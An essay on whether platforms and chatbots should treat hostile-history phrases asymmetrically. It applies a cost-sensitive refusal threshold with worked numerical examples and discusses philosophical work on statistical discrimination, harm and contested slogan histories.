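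The test has a weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes an objection by Hu to counterfactual tests in general. Suppose a man fires a woman for rejecting his advances. Whether he would have fired her if she had been a man depends on whether we also change whom he is attracted to. Similarly, the two phrases have different histories partly because the two groups do, so people can disagree about how much American history to change along with the fliers. A written rule about the slogans of hostile movements avoids some of this disagreement, because anyone can check whether the company applies it to both phrases.

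Such a rule could still affect mainly one group. The same encyclopedia entry discusses an employer who dismisses everyone under 5 feet 10 inches, and so dismisses more women than men without considering their sex. Many people would accept a height rule for firefighters if the job required it. By the same reasoning, a rule about slogans that mostly affects white users needs a benefit large enough to justify that effect.

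A group's status is harder to write into a rule than its history. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) reports that Reddit's first attempt at a new hate speech policy exempted groups "who are in the majority" from protection, and that Reddit had to revise it immediately. Women are a majority in many countries, so the exemption could have removed their protection. Ignoring status can also produce odd results. Facebook once protected white men from hate speech but not Black children, because gender was a protected category and childhood wasn't.

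Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can discriminate against an advantaged group. Some define discrimination by traits that shape many kinds of social interaction, such as race, so white people can face it as well as Black people. Others restrict it to traits of disadvantaged groups. Choosing the narrower definition doesn't settle whether a company should refuse a white user's poster, because the refusal may be unfair or pointless even if it isn't discrimination.

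A speaker's identity can count for or against them. When a drag queen uses a slur about themselves, their identity counts in their favour because it helps to explain what the words mean. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, identity counted against wealthy speakers, whose jokes chatbots judged malicious more often than the same jokes from poor speakers. Wealth alone is very little evidence of what a speaker intended.

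### A rule for choosing between two mistakes

A phrase's history is best treated as evidence about how the next person is using it. If people have mostly used a phrase to threaten others, the next person to use it is more likely to be making a threat. How likely a threat has to be before a company refuses depends on how bad it would be to allow a real threat and how bad it would be to refuse a harmless use.

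Let *p* be the probability that a use is hostile, *R* the cost of wrongly refusing an innocent use, and *H* the cost of wrongly allowing a hostile one. Correct decisions cost nothing for now. Then:

expected cost of refusing = (1 − *p*) × *R*

expected cost of allowing = *p* × *H*

Refusing is better when (1 − *p*) × *R* is less than *p* × *H*. Adding *p* × *R* to both sides gives *R* < *p* × (*R* + *H*), so the company should refuse when:

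*p* > *R* / (*R* + *H*)

The rule comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). It depends only on how harmful each kind of error is relative to the other, so a company doesn't have to measure the absolute harm of an insult. Elkan points out that a bank can sensibly block a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because fraud would cost so much more than annoying a customer. A company could likewise refuse a phrase that most people use innocently if the hostile uses do enough damage.

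In an invented example, 60 per cent of the uses of phrase A are hostile, compared with 2 per cent of the uses of phrase B. If refusing a harmless use is as bad as allowing a hostile one, the threshold for refusing a phrase is 50 per cent. The company therefore refuses A and allows B, although it has applied the same rule to both and the rule doesn't mention any group.

Suppose someone asks for phrase A for use in a classroom, and this context is ten times as common among innocent uses as among hostile ones. Without the context, the odds that a use of A is hostile are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. The context divides those odds by ten, to 0.15 to 1, so the probability is 0.15 / 1.15, or about 13 per cent, and the company should answer. Context can also make a hostile use more likely. If B appears with something fifty times as common among hostile uses as among innocent ones, such as a threat, the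 probability rises from 2 per cent to just over 50, and the company should refuse.

The result depends on the costs:

| Cost of allowing a hostile use, compared with wrongly refusing an innocent one | Threshold | A alone (60%) | A in a classroom (13%) | B alone (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 67% | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Equally bad | 50% | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| 10 times as bad | 9% | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
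| 100 times as bad | 1% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

People who agree completely about a phrase's history can therefore disagree about whether to refuse it. Two of them can also agree to treat A and B alike, one because they think hostile uses hardly matter and the other because they think those uses are catastrophic.

A company can also allow a phrase and add a note about its history. Suppose the note does a tenth as much harm to an innocent user as a refusal, and prevents half the harm of a hostile use. If refusing an innocent user and allowing a hostile use each count as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm for A alone is 0.60 if the company allows it, 0.40 if it refuses, and 0.34 if it allows it with a note. Douek argues for this kind of flexibility on the principle that a restriction on speech should be the mildest that achieves its purpose. Platforms can label a post, show it to fewer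 people, make it harder to share or block it in one country.

The weak point of the calculation is *p*. A classifier's score is an accurate probability only for a population like the one it was trained on. If a classifier trained on data in which half the uses were hostile gives a post a 90 per cent chance of being hostile, Elkan's correction reduces this to about 8 per cent on a platform where one use in a hundred is hostile. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) also warns that a model can be most confident about posts that divide human readers. A platform that sends only low-confidence posts to reviewers may therefore miss the satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language that most need human judgement.

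A phrase's rate of hostile use also depends on which uses we count. Phrase A might be hostile in 90 per cent of anonymous fliers and 5 per cent of family conversations. Bolinger (2019), in *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions*, gives the extreme example of a group made up of 99 violent murderers and you. Almost everyone in the group is a murderer, but that isn't evidence about you. A company that calculated its 60 per cent from posts on extremist forums would be making a similar mistake about people who use the phrase elsewhere.

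### Do different histories change the meaning or the harm?

Defenders of asymmetric treatment often say that the two phrases mean different things. This is true of "That's so gay", which any fluent speaker can recognise as an insult, but not of "It's okay to be white", which people still use and understand literally.

They can answer that words may carry a social meaning that comes from history, whatever their dictionary definitions. Some philosophers explain the wrongness of discrimination this way: firing a woman for being a woman expresses contempt because of how employers have treated women in the past, even if this employer feels none. The usual objection is that a tourist might utter a slur without knowing what it is. If nobody is hurt and the tourist wasn't careless, it is hard to see what moral difference the slur's conventional meaning makes. This suggests that social meaning matters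 because of what speakers intend and what hearers suffer, which the rule already includes in *p* and *H*.

The argument from harm is stronger, but easy to misuse. In 2022 Meta removed an Iranian user's post that said "death to Khamenei", Iran's supreme leader at the time. The Oversight Board read the phrase as "down with Khamenei" and ruled that the post was criticism. It added that the same words about the novelist Salman Rushdie would be more serious because of the danger to his life. Fisher and Howard (2024), in *Ambiguous Threats*, think the Board confused two questions. The danger to Rushdie shows how much harm a threat against him could do, but not whether a particular post is a threat.

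In the rule, a vulnerable target raises *H* but doesn't change *p*. A joke may hurt a poor listener more than a rich one, which is a reason for care, but the listener's poverty doesn't make the teller malicious.

Fisher and Howard would weigh a post's likely harm against its likely benefit only when it is unclear what the speaker is doing. They would leave up a post that is plainly criticism, even if it leads to violence. Otherwise a few dangerous fans could stop a celebrity from criticising anyone. They would remove a plain threat even if nobody could carry it out. In *Public Comment for Oversight Board Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru*, Gerbrandt and Howard (2025) applied this approach to a post that may have been a veiled threat. They found mixed signs of whether it was one, but concluded that Meta should have removed the post because human rights defenders face such serious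 danger.

A company that accepts a low threshold for flagging possible death threats can't simply use the same one for a slogan like "It's okay to be white", because missing a slogan usually does much less harm than missing a real threat.

### Innocent speakers pay for other people's conduct

If a company refuses phrase A, 40 per cent of the people it refuses have done nothing wrong. It refuses them because of how other people have used the same words. This looks like statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by the average behaviour of a group.

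The complaint could be that the company has failed to treat these people as individuals. Beeghly argues in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* that such a failure can't explain what is wrong with stereotyping. That idea wouldn't explain much here either, since any rule about words treats everyone who uses them as a member of a class. It matters more whether people chose to be in the class, as they choose their words but not their race. Bolinger holds that statistics about a group are the wrong sort of fact to weaken someone's claim against being harmed if they can't control their membership of the group or how its other members behave.

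Choice isn't enough, though. Bolinger (2020), in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, explains that a person loses the right to complain only if they also did something that people generally recognise as threatening. If a man follows a woman at night and rushes at her, meaning only to scare her, and she uses a stun gun on him, he can't complain that she wronged him. In another case, a very reliable source wrongly tells a dignitary that a guest is an assassin, and she uses a stun gun on the guest when he comes to shake hands. She had excellent evidence, but the guest does have a complaint, because he did nothing of that kind.

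Bolinger's account allows people to act on a signal of aggression only under certain conditions:

- Better evidence isn't available at a reasonable cost.
- Everyone in the community knows what the signal means.
- Innocent people can usually avoid giving the signal without an unfair sacrifice.

It is unfair to expect people to give up a legitimate cultural identity, so a hoodie or a Black working-class dialect can't count as a signal, no matter how many people find it threatening.

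Losing a post is trivial compared with being hit by a stun gun, but the conditions are useful for phrases too. "It's okay to be white" is easy to avoid, but many people have never heard of the campaign. Most people who chant "From the river to the sea" have probably heard the objections by now, but Palestinians would give up a good deal by abandoning it. Reclaimed slurs are part of how some communities talk. Better evidence is often easy to get, because a platform can look at the thread and a chatbot can read the rest of the conversation. A company fails Bolinger's test if it refuses because of the phrase alone when it could easily have checked the context.

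Bolinger suggests that groups that became privileged by imposing unjust burdens on others may have to accept greater burdens to avoid sending a signal, which would support asymmetric treatment more directly. On that view, a company could expect white users to give up a sentence more readily than Black users. But people don't choose to belong to a privileged group any more than they choose to belong to a suspected one, so someone who rejects the use of racial statistics as unfair to individuals has reason to be wary of this idea too.

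Courts sometimes refuse to hold a defendant liable on statistics alone, even when the statistics are reliable. *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* attributes this to the state's duty to guard against harming innocent people, which the state neglects if it acts on figures that leave open whether the defendant is innocent. A strike against a user's account for typing phrase A would have the same fault.

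The best reply is that platforms can't hold a court-style hearing for every post. Facebook acted on more than 105 million posts in the last quarter of 2020 alone. Douek concludes that a platform has to decide which kind of mistake it prefers to make. That is right about the system as a whole, but it supports taking more care when the penalty is more severe. Software can add a note to a post based on a probability, but closing an account should require evidence about its owner.

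### The refusal sends a message

A white user who can't get a chatbot to write "It's okay to be white" may conclude that the company thinks it isn't. That conclusion is predictable, so the company should count it as part of the harm of a wrongful refusal, even though defenders of the refusal can say that the user has misunderstood and that no history of contempt for white people gives the refusal a demeaning meaning. If the user's conclusion doubles that harm, the threshold rises from 50 to 67 per cent and the company should allow phrase A.

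The 2017 campaign creates a further problem, because its planners wanted people to refuse. So far the rule has assumed that it costs nothing to refuse a hostile use. If it costs *M*, Elkan's general formula gives:

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *H* − *M*)

With *R* and *H* both 1 and *M* at 0.5, the threshold is again 67 per cent. If *M* is as large as *H*, the company should never refuse, even when it is certain that the user is hostile. This applies to someone who asks a chatbot for five words in order to publish a screenshot of the refusal, since they gain almost nothing from the words and a lot from the refusal. It doesn't apply to a stranger who writes "Have a totally joyful day" under a Jewish woman's video, because the stranger wants her to read the comment and gains little from its removal.

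A company can refuse a request without accusing the user of anything. In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Bolinger discusses someone who assumes that Jones is a janitor because most of the Salvadoreans at a school are janitors. Even if the assumption is probably true, a mistake could do enough harm that the person isn't justified in accepting it. Similarly, a 60 per cent chance that a user is a white supremacist may be a reason to decline a request, but it doesn't entitle the company to believe that the user is one, or to write a refusal that implies it.

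### Contested and manufactured histories

If companies treat a phrase's history as evidence, pranksters have little power over a common word like "google", because their posts barely change the share of its uses that are hostile. They have more power over a rare phrase, especially if filters drive sincere speakers away from it, so a company should be slow to refuse a phrase whose hostile history is new.

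Contested histories are harder to judge because each side may have some evidence. The Oversight Board's members and the German courts argued about "From the river to the sea" without knowing what share of its uses were hostile. Counting would help, but a sample of 50, the minimum for Meta's slur lists, could easily be too small. If 30 of 50 uses of phrase A were hostile, the true share could be from about 46 to 72 per cent, so the company still wouldn't know whether A passes a 50 per cent threshold. A sample of several hundred would settle that, but people would still disagree about what counts as hostile. Someone who thinks any call for a single Palestinian state is hostile will count differently from someone who doesn't.

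### Users can't predict the rule

A list of banned words is crude, but people can learn it, whereas they can't look up the probability that their own post is hostile. Fisher and Howard think users have a real interest in knowing how a platform will treat what they say, and that unclear rules make it harder to express themselves. Douek acknowledges the related criticism that weighing each case in context makes decisions less predictable and uniform.

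However, fixed rules are less predictable than they look. Few users would have guessed that Facebook protected white men but not Black children. Human judgement also varies. *The Gray Area* (2026) examines cases in which at least two Reddit moderators made opposite decisions. Some involved trolling or organised raids on a forum, where the users' intent was unclear.

A company can do the calculation in private and publish the result as a short rule. The rule would name the phrase, give the reason and the date of the last count, and list the uses that are always acceptable, such as quoting and teaching. Users could then predict most decisions without knowing any probabilities. But hostile users can also read the rule and switch to another phrase.

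Fisher and Howard also suggest that software could ask the author of an ambiguous post to clarify it. They think speakers may be vague when little is at stake, but have a duty to be clear when a misunderstanding would be dangerous. Their example is Donald Trump telling his supporters to "fight like hell" before the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Asking for clarification seems fairer than removing a post without warning, because an innocent author can reword it.

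### Removing, explaining and writing

The costs of the two mistakes change with what the company is doing, so the same phrase can deserve different answers in different places. The costs below are invented:

| Decision | Wrongly refusing | Wrongly allowing | Threshold | Phrase A alone (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A platform removes a post | 2 | 1 | 67% | Leave it up |
| A chatbot explains the phrase | 10 | 1 | 91% | Explain it |
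| A chatbot writes fifty leaflets | 1 | 4 | 20% | Decline |

Many philosophers think it is harder to justify doing harm than allowing it. That gives a platform a reason to set *R* above *H*, except when the post is a credible threat. A chatbot that writes leaflets has the opposite reason, because refusing only withholds its help.

Explaining a phrase is the easiest case, because a white supremacist who asks what the slogan means learns nothing new. People who ask for explanations are also less likely to be hostile than people who post the phrase, so even 60 per cent is too high an estimate for this row. Hardly any history is bad enough to justify refusing to explain a phrase.

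For the leaflets, the details of the request matter more than the phrase. The classroom context lowers the probability of hostile use for A to 13 per cent, below the threshold of 20, so the chatbot should help the teacher. But if hostile users learn to mention classrooms, and the context becomes only twice as common among innocent uses as among hostile ones, the probability rises to about 43 per cent. The chatbot should then decline or offer a worksheet that explains the slogan instead.

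Some requests make their purpose so plain that the history is irrelevant. If a user wants leaflets telling either the Black families or the white families on a street to move out, the chatbot should refuse, whatever slogan the user wants at the top.
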